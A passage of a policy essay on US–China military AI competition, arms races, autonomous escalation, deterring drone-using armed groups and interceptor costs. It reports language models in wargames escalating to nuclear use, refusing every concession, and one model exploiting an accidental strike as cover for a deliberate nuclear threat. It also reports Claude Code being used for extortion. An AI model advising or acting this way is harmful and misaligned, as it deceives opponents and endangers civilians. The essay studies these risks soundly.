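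If Fearon persuaded Beijing that the chance of a decisive advantage was only 10 percent, the combined chance could not exceed 10 percent even if Beijing expected the worst of Washington. Judging from these invented figures, a pledge seems to matter most when a rival takes the possibility of domination seriously but is unsure of American intentions. A rival that thinks domination is impossible hardly needs a pledge, while one that is certain the United States could and would dominate it will need drastic measures as well as a pledge.

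The risk of a preventive attack is lowest when both sides expect parity to last, because neither expects to fall behind. An equal race toward a sudden breakthrough would be less safe. Patell and Guest note that a small lead in AI might grow into a much larger one, so each country could fear that the other was about to pull far ahead. The United States is already ahead in general models, so it could reach parity only by letting China catch up, and would then depend on China not overtaking it.

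A modest American lead carries little more risk than parity as long as China doesn't expect it to become decisive. Trying to turn that lead into a monopoly is the most dangerous course, because it gives China its best reason to attack before the United States succeeds, and success would tempt the United States to attack anyone who started to catch up.

A pledge can reduce the danger of either kind of lead, but new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead Beijing to think the United States expects to have such weapons soon. Washington could avoid sending that signal by making China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons more secure, for example by giving up efforts to track Chinese missile submarines. Beijing would have less to fear from an American lead in AI if it were more confident that those submarines would survive an attack.

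## Whether arms races and faster weapons make war more likely

Two countries can go to war even if neither plans a preventive attack. An arms race might make them so hostile that an ordinary dispute turns into a war, or automated weapons might start a battle before anyone in charge has decided to fight. Avoiding one of these dangers does not remove the other. Rival navies could stop buying ships and still install software that fires too readily on the ships they have. They could also race to buy more ships but require a captain's order for every shot.

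### Arms races before wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at which of 99 serious disputes between major powers became all-out wars. For each country in a dispute, he estimated how quickly its military spending had been growing, then multiplied the two countries' rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

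A gap between 82 percent and 4 percent is suspiciously large for international politics, and critics soon found problems. Wallace multiplied the two rivals' growth rates, which can make one country's build-up look like a race. The product is 100 if both raise spending by 10 percent a year, but also if one raises it by 50 percent and the other by 2 percent. Wallace also split the world wars into many separate wars, one for each pair of opposing countries. A war between three countries and three others enters the data nine times, and if all six had been arming, it looks like nine confirmations of the theory.

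Paul Diehl, another political scientist, changed both the measure and the counting method in 1983 and got a very different result. In his data from 1816 to 1970, 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25 percent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, since one fewer war after a build-up would have lowered the 25 percent to 17 percent.

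Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by combining the critics' measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. In one test using Diehl's measure on 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 percent). If arms races made no difference, only about 6 of the 53 should have become wars. Excluding the disputed pairs from the world wars changed the result little. Sample also found that many countries whose arms race had seemed to end peacefully were at war with each other within five years.

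Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states show much the same pattern. War followed 21 percent of the confrontations that came after a mutual build-up and 8 percent of the rest. Disputes therefore become wars more often after an arms race, though far less reliably than Wallace thought. In Sample's test, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race never became wars.

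### Hostility as a common cause

Countries usually arm because they already expect trouble, so the same hostility could produce both the weapons and the war. Suppose 100 pairs of countries are hostile and another 100 are fairly friendly. Thirty percent of the hostile pairs and 5 percent of the friendly pairs will go to war, whether or not they have arms races. If 80 of the hostile pairs and 20 of the friendly pairs have arms races, 25 of the 100 racing pairs will go to war, compared with 10 of the 100 others. That is close to the gap Sample found, even though arms races cause no wars in this example. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* by calling for research on whether arms races lead to war directly, indirectly or only in appearance.

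The data could also be missing wars that arms races prevented. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, pointed out that earlier studies could not separate the arms races that deter from those that escalate. Those studies looked only at rivals already in a dispute, so they left out rivals that avoided one because both sides were too well armed. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 20 get into a dispute, 5 of which become wars. Another 100 pairs don't race, and 80 get into a dispute, 8 of which become wars. A researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that arms races raise the risk of war from 10 to 25 percent, although the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

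Gibler and colleagues therefore studied whole rivalries, including the quiet years, and found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and wars. The finding is evidence against the hope that arms races usually keep the peace. It does not show that the weapons caused the wars, because rivals may start to arm when they see a war coming.

All these studies also measure arms races by spending or troop numbers, which would barely change if a software update let an existing fleet of drones choose its own targets.

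### When building up is the right response

The political scientist Charles Glaser thinks a government deciding whether to build weapons should compare the likely results of building and not building, rather than ask whether arms races go together with wars. If its rival intends to attack, building may be the safest choice, and a war that follows results from the rival's aims, not the arms race. An arms race does harm when a country builds weapons even though restraint or an agreement would have left it safer.

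Glaser argues that the right choice depends partly on how strong a country already is, what it knows about its rival's motives, and the kinds of weapons involved. If defending is easier than attacking, and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a country can protect itself without frightening a peaceful neighbor. If attacking is easier, or nobody can tell the two kinds apart, even a peaceful country may have to choose between being vulnerable and looking aggressive.

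Military AI often makes offensive and defensive weapons hard to tell apart. A coastal battery is plainly for defense because it cannot move, but a drone that guards a beach today could attack a port after a software update, if it had the range. Short range is therefore one of the few reassuring features a rival can check by looking at the hardware.

Glaser's argument helps supporters of keeping pace, because it means that even a solid link between arms races and war would not show that the United States should stop building. Britain's slow rearmament in the 1930s is the usual example of building too little. But under Glaser's argument, supporters must also show that a particular weapon leaves the country safer after the rival has responded. The rival's hostility is not enough to show this, because a hostile rival that feels threatened may be even more dangerous.

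### Whether military AI is an arms race

Paul Scharre argued in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition in military AI did not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank, and that countries may race to adopt it throughout their economies. Such a race can greatly shift economic power. In 1790 China had about a third of world manufacturing, but by 1900, after Europe had industrialized, China had 6 percent and Europe 62 percent.

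Recent American budgets have weakened part of this argument. The 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is about 240 times what the office started with in late 2025. That money is for weapons and the systems that direct them, not for a technology like electricity, and the increase is certainly unusually fast. (A request is not yet spending, and some of the increase may come from putting existing programs under a new heading.)

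An arms race also needs a rival that is building quickly in response. American officials regularly justify their speed by pointing to China, so the American side of the reaction is easy to document. The Chinese side is much harder to document because outside estimates of China's drone output are so rough. Wallace's measure multiplies the two countries' growth rates, so the result is unknown as long as China's rate is, even though the American rate is huge. Russia and Ukraine fit the definition better, since each has raised its drone production into the millions to keep up with the other. But they were already at war, so their case cannot be used to test whether arms races lead to war.

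Scharre thought military AI was dangerous even without a true arms race. If commanders believe, even wrongly, that a rival is about to field a new system, they may skip tests to field theirs first, and an unsafe weapon could then cause an accident that escalates. The Pentagon's current preference for speed over caution makes this warning more relevant than it was in 2021.

### How a battle could start by itself

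An American destroyer and a Chinese one might meet in disputed waters, each surrounded by its own drones. A missile that flies 300 meters per second reaches a ship 30 kilometers away in 100 seconds. If an interceptor needs 40 seconds to meet the missile at a safe distance, the crew has 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the missile comes from a drone only 15 kilometers away, the crew has 10 seconds. Nobody can call Washington or Beijing in that time, so the captain has good reason to let software decide.

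The other captain has reasoned the same way, so two programs are now reacting to each other. Both may work as designed and still produce a result neither navy wants. Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers let software set their prices for the same biology book. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round raised the price by about 27 percent, and it passed $23 million before a person noticed. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem. The American and Chinese navies cannot easily test their programs together, because neither will show the other its code.

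The captains also have more trouble reading each other's intentions when nobody is aboard the craft in front of them. Sending sailors into a disputed area suggests that a government cares about the outcome, because it is risking their lives, while sending a drone boat risks only money. The other side may take the boat for a bluff and ram it, or may read a navigation error as a deliberate challenge.

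Finally, each navy may give its software more authority because it fears being too slow and expects the other to do the same. If the Chinese ship's software can fire in one second, an American captain who insists on approving each shot could lose the ship before deciding. Rendall and colleagues worry that this pressure could extend to decisions about nuclear weapons. In a crisis, officials overwhelmed by AI-generated information might rely too much on a machine's judgment, and an enemy might feed that machine misleading data. Rendall and colleagues grant that handing some decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational, because machines may be less prone to human emotions and errors of reasoning.

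This chain of events is plausible, but people could break it at several points. The two ships' programs cannot start a battle if neither is programmed to fire first. A ten-second fight between drones is also small, and leaders would have to respond with larger attacks to turn it into a war. They would normally have hours or days to decide. The danger is much greater if software also controls the weapons that both sides would use next, such as missiles aimed at each other's air bases.

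### What happened in wargames

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. This is risky because the signal works by making an accident more likely.

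The game also gave some support to the worry about weak signals. The RAND team concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. But replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

RAND called its work exploratory. A single wargame can show that something might happen, but not how often. The game's designers also decide how the imaginary weapons behave, and if their rules make the weapons quick to shoot, the players will probably see unintended shooting.

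CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argued that nobody had properly tested the warnings about AI and escalation, and reported on a game held in early 2023 to test them. Its 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The organizers randomly assigned the players to two groups, giving one an intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities and telling the other that those capabilities were unknown. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's moves, which the organizers had scripted to become steadily more aggressive.

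In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of measure. This is some evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI does not by itself make experienced people more likely to choose force early in a crisis. But the group without the estimate talked more about its uncertainty and wanted more diplomatic contact to reduce it.

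The result is weaker evidence about fast weapons, because people made all of Green State's decisions and had time to discuss them, so no software could start a fight. With about 15 players in each group, the games could also have missed a fairly large effect. CSIS itself expected gaps in knowledge about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting had begun. It warned that an attack on the networks that feed a rival's AI might blind the rival's leaders, who could then fear a nuclear strike. Some Green State players worried that Purple State's warning software would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS thought this unlikely, since wars are so rare that a program trained on past data should seldom predict one.

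### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

Uncrewed weapons might also make crises easier to contain, because a government that loses one has no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump prepared to bomb Iranian targets, then called off the attack and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The two governments argued about who was to blame, but neither attacked the other.

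Two cases cannot prove much, and both governments had other reasons to avoid a war. Still, a dead or captured American crew would plausibly have made restraint harder in 2019, and Trump said as much. This undercuts the worry about weak signals, because having no crew at risk makes a drone less convincing as a threat but also makes its loss easier to accept.

But because losing a drone matters less than losing a crewed aircraft, rivals are also more willing to shoot one down. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 10 percent chance of leading to wider fighting, while shooting down a drone has a 2 percent chance. Switching to drones then makes wider fighting less likely only if it leads to fewer than five times as many shootdowns. Governments may also send drones on provocative flights that they would not risk with a pilot. And if a country relies on a few drones to detect missile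 launches, losing them could frighten its leaders more than losing a fighter jet and its pilot.

The argument is strongest for isolated incidents, when leaders have time to notice that nobody died. It gives little reassurance about the encounter between the two destroyers, because the drones' software reacts before any leader learns of a loss and can decide to forgive it.

### Language models as national leaders

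AI can escalate a conflict through fast weapons, but also when officials ask a general model what to do and follow bad advice. Researchers have tested this second danger by asking language models to play the leaders. In an early experiment, covered by Discover, Juan-Pablo Rivera of the Georgia Institute of Technology and colleagues put commercial models through wargames like those people use to test military and diplomatic strategies. Several of the models tended to escalate, according to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

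In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) studied what makes a model choose war. He wrote five scenarios that resembled recent or possible conflicts, such as an invasion of a self-governing island. In each, he varied seven facts, including the chance of a quick victory, public support at home and the expected number of civilian deaths. Each fact had two values, which gave 128 versions of every scenario and 640 in all. He ran each version 100 times on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100.

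The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the scores were above 50. High public support raised the score by 26 points and good odds of victory by 23. International condemnation lowered it by only 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, and heavy civilian deaths by 6. A closing window of opportunity, the main motive for a preventive attack, made almost no difference.

Other models gave quite different answers when Chupilkin tested them on one of the scenarios. GPT-4o's average score was 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39. A closing window raised Sonnet's score by 19 points, and, strangely, good odds of victory lowered it by 8. An official choosing an adviser would surely care more about the difference in average scores than about the consistency Chupilkin emphasizes, which is that public support affected every model's score.

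The experiment is also flawed because every scenario ended with the question of whether to invade Country B, even the one in which Country B was a friend asking for help against an invasion. That scenario got the highest scores, presumably because the model treated the question as whether to help Country B. Each exercise ended after one answer, so the experiment cannot show how a model reacts when an opponent retaliates.

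Payne, who is at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorized attack. Only that player knew it was an accident.

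In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In games without one, it was so cautious that it lost all four of its matches against the other models, which began to exploit its caution. When the scenario set a date by which the dispute would end, it won six of eight matches and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Claude won all six of its matches without a deadline but only two of six with one. In one of those defeats, Claude was close to total victory with a turn left and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened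 a strategic nuclear strike and won.

The clearest examples of unintended escalation came from the accidents. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, but GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing something slightly less extreme. In one case, it had ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets only, which it described as "controlled," and the program turned them into an attack on everything. Opponents could not tell accidents from deliberate attacks, and some models took advantage of this. After one accident, Claude reasoned that the confusion might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

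These numbers don't measure how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend nuclear war. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Because one side had to win, a losing player also had little reason to make concessions, whereas a real leader might make them to save millions of lives. Payne had no human players for comparison. In an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, which he cites, models were more aggressive than national security experts, though many of their answers were similar. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

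Payne's deadlines also differ from the time pressure that fast weapons create. His models could take as long as they needed on each move, but they faced defeat when the game ended, which would be soon. His games are therefore better evidence about desperation than about speed, and the models' reasoning resembles the reasoning behind a preventive attack.

The games partly support both sides of the American debate. GPT-5.2 lost the games without a deadline even though it had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, because they did not believe it would use them and so were not deterred. But when GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of those scenarios, neither side used a nuclear weapon for 40 turns, although one of them slowly lost territory.

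Militaries may trust a language model's advice in a crisis because it behaved well in calmer tests. That mistake is more likely than letting a model decide on nuclear war, which, as Payne says, nobody is proposing. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it the safest of the three models. A military that wants such advice should also test its models when they are losing and running out of time, and check whether they ever recommend giving something up.

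## Whether matching nonstate groups' capabilities deters them

A government considering war has cities, armies and its own survival to lose. Many armed groups have much less to lose or are hard to find, yet advocates of keeping pace usually treat them like hostile states. Milley and Schmidt, for example, warned that better technology would make both more willing to attack. But the armed groups best known for their drones were not deterred from using them against opponents with far better aircraft.

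### What armed groups have done

In October 2016 the Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden inside a drone. Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) reports that by the next spring, during the battle for Mosul, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. It used ordinary quadcopters fitted with a plastic tube and a small motor that released a grenade. Drone operators also guided suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul by radio or phone. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, recalled a day early in 2017 when 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Coalition jets controlled the airspace above the drones, but troops on the ground could shoot back only with small arms.

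By September 2017, reported sightings had fallen to seven a month. The group had lost Mosul by then, so defeat explains the decline better than deterrence does.

The Houthis have heavier weapons and a longer reach. They began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, and this August they reportedly killed three crew members on a cargo vessel (Mostafa, *Cargo vessel struck off Yemen's coast with casualties reported*, 2026). Their war with Saudi Arabia resumed in July. On November 29 they said they had hit the port of Jeddah and two gas plants, but nobody has independently verified this (The Defense Post, *Houthis Claim Attack on Jeddah Port After Coalition Strikes Ras Isa*, 2026).

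Mexican cartels mostly use armed drones against civilians, local defense forces and each other. NCITE, a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska, counted 221 such incidents in Mexico from 2021 to 2025. The incidents killed 77 people, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). Attacks on police and soldiers are rarer but seem to be increasing. In October 2025, three drones hit a prosecutor's office in Tijuana, a mile from the American border. Officials told Vincent (2026) that the cartels also use drones at the border to watch American personnel and look for smuggling routes (*Cartel drone ops on the U.S.-Mexico border 'get more creative every day'*).

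Few of these drones appear to have relied on AI. Steckler found that even the American military's drones still need a lot of help from pilots. The clearest case of a nonstate attacker using advanced AI comes from cybercrime. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much to demand. So armed groups do not yet have much military AI for the United States to match, although one person with a good model can now do work that once took a team of hackers.

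### Why punishment often fails

Punishment deters attackers only if they expect it. Suppose a group values an attack at 10 and the harm from American retaliation at 50. A government that launches missiles from its own territory can be nearly certain of retaliation, so it holds back. A group that sees only a 10 percent chance of being found expects a harm of 5, so it attacks. Buying more attack drones would not deter the group, because the United States already has enough firepower to destroy it once it is found. Better intelligence could deter the group by raising the chance of finding it above 20 percent.

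Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, call this the "return address problem." In 136 of the 221 Mexican incidents, or about 60 percent, researchers could not tell which group was responsible. Mexican police may know more than the public record shows, but a threat to punish one cartel loses much of its force if another could have flown the drone.

Trager and Zagorcheva describe deterrence as a bargain in which the other side must also believe that it will be better off if it complies. If the United States intends to destroy a group no matter what the group does, the group has little reason to hold back. American officials who promise to eliminate a cartel or militia therefore weaken their own threats against it.

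The Houthis are easier to punish than most groups because they govern territory and depend on ports for fuel and other imports. On March 15, 2025, the United States began a bombing campaign to stop their attacks on shipping. Hegseth said the campaign was about "restoring deterrence," according to the Washington Examiner's *Is Trump's war with the Houthis really over?* American forces reportedly carried out more than 1,100 airstrikes and lost two fighter jets worth $67 million each, according to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research organization. The campaign cost about $1 billion in its first month.

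The American bombing campaign against the Houthis ended after 52 days, when the group agreed to stop targeting American warships and American-flagged vessels (CTC Sentinel, 2025). The agreement did not protect other countries' ships. Punishment therefore achieved something, but much less than the free navigation Washington had wanted. American officials also said that the cost and the danger to pilots had helped persuade Trump to stop, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the Houthis may have deterred the United States as well. ACLED's *Red Sea hall of mirrors* points out that the Houthis can disrupt world shipping with a few well-placed hits, which makes it very hard to end the threat by bombing them.

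The best evidence that the threat of punishment deters nonstate groups may be the cartels' apparent reluctance to kill Americans. Heritage Foundation's *How the Drug Lords Learned Drone War in Ukraine* argues that they probably fear American retaliation. That is plausible, because a cartel has leaders and a profitable business to protect. But killing Americans would also bring a cartel little profit, so it might refrain even without a threat. And if fear is the reason, the cartels fear American military power in general, and nothing suggests that the number of American drones matters to them. Fear has also not stopped them from flying surveillance drones at the border, probably because they doubt that the United States would start a war over a surveillance drone.

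### Threatening political aims

Trager and Zagorcheva think critics gave up too early on deterring terrorists. Even people willing to die for a cause care whether it succeeds, and a state that cannot find them may still be able to help or hurt their cause. The state can offer a group part of what it wants and threaten to take that part away.

Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political goals and warned that it would lose those gains if it cooperated with al-Qaeda. The group wanted self-rule much more than a global war, so it had reason to take the threat seriously. They thought that such groups might even provide intelligence on al-Qaeda's operatives. The Front signed a peace agreement in 2014 and later led the government of a new autonomous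 region, which fits their argument, although many other things contributed to the peace.

Deterrence requires some outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. The Houthis want to rule Yemen, and outside powers can make that easier or harder. The Islamic State wanted a caliphate, which no government could grant even in part. Cartels want money more than political power, so threats to their profits may matter more to them.

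A group's suppliers can also be easier to deter than its fighters, because many have lawful businesses and comfortable lives to lose. Two Bangladeshi brothers helped the Islamic State obtain drones and parts through companies they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. The threat of prison might have stopped some of their business partners, even if it could not have stopped the men flying the drones. That threat would have to come from prosecutors and customs officers, and it does not depend on matching the group's drones.

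### The price of stopping a drone

If threats often fail, the United States has to be able to stop attacks. It has mostly relied on expensive missiles designed to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. According to Michael Horowitz, engineers developed most American air defenses before cheap long-range precision weapons existed.

Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone similar to some that the Houthis use, costs about $20,000 to $50,000, according to Michigan Public (2026). A modern Patriot missile costs about $4 million, and US forces normally fire at least two at each target, as Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* explains. The Sting, a Ukrainian drone that rams other drones, costs as little as $1,400, according to Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*. Another Ukrainian model costs about $1,000.

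Suppose a group launches 100 attack drones that cost $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in total. Assume that a Patriot missile hits 90 percent of the time, an interceptor drone hits half the time, and each shot is independent. These hit rates are invented, but the prices are current. A defender could fire two Patriots at each attack drone, send five interceptor drones after each one, or send the interceptor drones first and fire Patriots at any attack drones that survive.

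| Defense against 100 attack drones | Cost of interceptors | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two Patriots for each drone | $800 million | 1 |
| Five interceptor drones for each drone | $0.7 million | About 3 |
| Interceptor drones, then two Patriots for each survivor | About $26 million | Almost none |

The Patriots alone cost more than 200 times as much as the attack. The interceptor drones cost a fifth as much as the attack but let a few more drones through. Using both costs far less than using only Patriots, stops more drones, and would use about six Patriots instead of 200. In the war with Iran, there were signs within weeks that the United States might run out of interceptors before Iran ran out of drones. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert, therefore says that capacity matters even more than low cost, WHMI's *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches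 low-cost interceptors* reports.

Cheap interceptors also need radar, crews, software and training, which the table leaves out. They protect a smaller area than a Patriot and cannot stop the ballistic missiles that the Houthis have fired at Riyadh. There may also be too little time for a second layer of defense. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that an interceptor's price should be compared with the damage it prevents, not with the price of the drone. A $4 million missile is a bargain if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. That is a good reason to fire the missile when nothing else can stop the drone, but not to send the destroyer to sea without cheaper interceptors.

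Buying more attack drones would not reduce any of the costs in the table. Those drones could destroy some launchers before the enemy used them, but more than a thousand airstrikes on Yemen did not end the Houthi threat. Against armed groups, keeping pace should therefore mean fielding defenses that improve as fast as the groups' weapons. These defenses would still need AI, for instance to tell small drones from birds.

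A good defense makes each attack less likely to succeed, but it may not deter a group that can look for an easier target or a new method. Officers on the Mexican border report that the cartels keep changing their tactics after being caught. Defense is still worth the money because it saves lives whether or not it discourages the next attack, while punishment that fails to deter prevents much less harm.

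### Counter-drone work at home

Since August 2025, a Pentagon task force, JIATF-401, has coordinated American defenses against drones. It has run large technology tests, bought equipment and worked with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. At the task force's anniversary meeting this August, its commander, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said it still had "a ton of work to do" (Vincent 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*). Officials were still trying to set up a national network for tracking drones.

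Stopping drones inside the United States is difficult partly for legal reasons. A soldier in Yemen can shoot at any drone that approaches him, but jamming or shooting down a drone near an American airport may endanger passengers, and the drone may belong to a careless hobbyist. In October Hegseth ordered faster work on the problem, and in November several agencies agreed on how to stop drones without endangering civilians (Vincent 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

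The results so far are hard to judge. Troops on the Mexican border have handheld jammers and other equipment, but their commanders won't say how many drones they see or stop. Unauthorized flights over sensitive American sites were still surging in early December, according to *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026). Better sensors may account for some of the increase, since they detect flights that nobody would have noticed before. But there is no public evidence that the new defenses have discouraged anyone from flying.

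### Pathogens and propaganda

Advanced AI could give a small group something more dangerous than drones. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power and argues that the greater danger is the spread of mass-casualty weapons and tools of subversion to individuals and small groups. AGI might help them make biological or chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological ones.

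He worries less about governments using such weapons, because they fear retaliation and might infect their own people. But if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he thinks more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Deterrence could fail even if it worked on nearly everyone. If one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, there would be about 80 such people, and a threat that deterred nine-tenths of them would leave eight. An American arsenal of biological weapons would not stop those eight, but vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on dangerous materials might.

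Fearon presents this as his best guess. He notes that a group has to manufacture and deliver a weapon as well as design it, which has probably held terrorists back in the past. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that obstacle, but experts disagree about whether anyone could design one that worked well.

He uses "subversion" to mean influence campaigns that make people distrust each other and their government. Social media already helps such campaigns, and AI could make them more effective. He doubts that anyone could use AI to persuade most of a country to believe the same thing, and expects more division and suspicion instead. Interceptors cannot stop such campaigns, and an American propaganda campaign aimed at the group responsible would not restore trust at home.

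Fearon sees a common interest here between the United States and China, because a pandemic that terrorists started in one country would soon reach the other. The superpowers shared a similar interest during the Cold War, when both stood to lose if more countries built nuclear weapons. But the same AI tools could help scientists develop medicines, so limits on dangerous research might also block valuable work. Fearon is less hopeful about cooperation against subversion, since governments run propaganda campaigns themselves.

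If he is right, the two governments could restrict some uses of AI together without either gaining a military advantage over the other. His argument also gives both governments a reason to protect their most capable models from theft. If they neglect security while racing each other, a terrorist group could steal the winner's model and use it.

### Where the weapons and skills come from

Advocates of restraint can argue that governments supply the groups they fear. Iran, for example, backs the Houthis. Members of Mexican cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's forces to learn to fly attack drones (Altman 2025, *Cartel Members Fought In Ukraine To Learn FPV Drone Skills*). Online guides and AI now help spread such knowledge further, according to Small Wars Journal. On this view, each new military program produces designs and trained people that later end up elsewhere.

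Supporters of keeping pace answer that armed groups would get what they need anyway. The Islamic State bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in seven countries. A sophisticated high school student could reportedly have built its bomb release. When the coalition tried to make all of Mosul a no-fly zone for commercial drones, the group reportedly got around this by changing the drones' software or covering their GPS units with aluminum. Investigators traced nine captured drones and found that they had not come from the sellers the Bangladeshi brothers used, so closing one supply network would not have been enough.

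American restraint would not keep small drones from cartels, which can order quadcopters online. The Houthis' long-range weapons depend much more on government help, but that help comes from Iran, and American restraint would not stop it. Governments' role in spreading skills falls between these two cases, because large drone wars train thousands of pilots, some of whom may later work for criminals.

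The charge is stronger for general AI models, since only a few companies can build the best ones. Anthropic could ban the extortionist because he was using Claude through its own service. It could not have done so if he had run a model's downloaded weights on his own computers. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Kimi K3 succeeded at a network attack in one of ten tries, and a criminal who can run many copies of such a model may need only one success.

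The United States could therefore keep dangerous capabilities from armed groups for a while by discouraging American companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. This would not weaken its own forces, which could still use the models. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if Chinese companies kept publishing their weights, the delay might last only that long. Seven months could still be enough to repair many of the software flaws that the American models had found. Building defenses against a new pathogen would take far longer, so for that Washington would need Chinese companies to withhold their weights too.

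## Whether rivals would return restraint, and whether it can be checked

Washington would need Beijing's help to keep the most dangerous AI models away from terrorists, and a rival's help with most other limits on military AI. A rival that would gain a great deal from being the only side to build a military AI system has little reason to help, but one that would rather neither side built it may only need to be convinced that the United States will keep its word.

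### Two games

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to build some new weapon. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. In a prisoner's dilemma like the one about racing to AGI, the best outcome for each country is to be the only one with the weapon:

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
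| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries build, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3. Trust does not help, because the United States would still build even if it were certain that China would show restraint.

In an assurance game, each country most prefers that neither has the weapon. It might be expensive, prone to accidents and likely to make a rival nervous:

| | China holds back | China builds |
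|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the better choice depends on how much the United States trusts China to hold back. If it thinks China will do so with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above 50 percent. If holding back while China builds were a disaster worth −2 instead of 1, *q* would have to be above 80 percent.

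A government might also prefer that both sides build military AI rather than that neither does, for instance because it expects to build better systems than its rival. Game theorists call this situation deadlock, and no treaty can resolve it.

The best evidence of which game a government is playing is what it does when it believes its rivals don't have a weapon. The United States kept making atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had any, which suggests that it valued being the only country with them. A government's reaction to a treaty with good inspections can also help identify deadlock, because a government in deadlock should refuse the treaty, while governments in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game should want it equally.

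Whether a country would gain by matching its rivals' restraint probably depends on the kind of military AI. Letting software order a nuclear launch looks like an assurance game, since a country would gain little from it if its rivals kept humans in charge. Guidance software for attack drones looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. It has made Ukraine's drones far more likely to hit their targets, and an army at war would want that accuracy whether or not its enemy had it.

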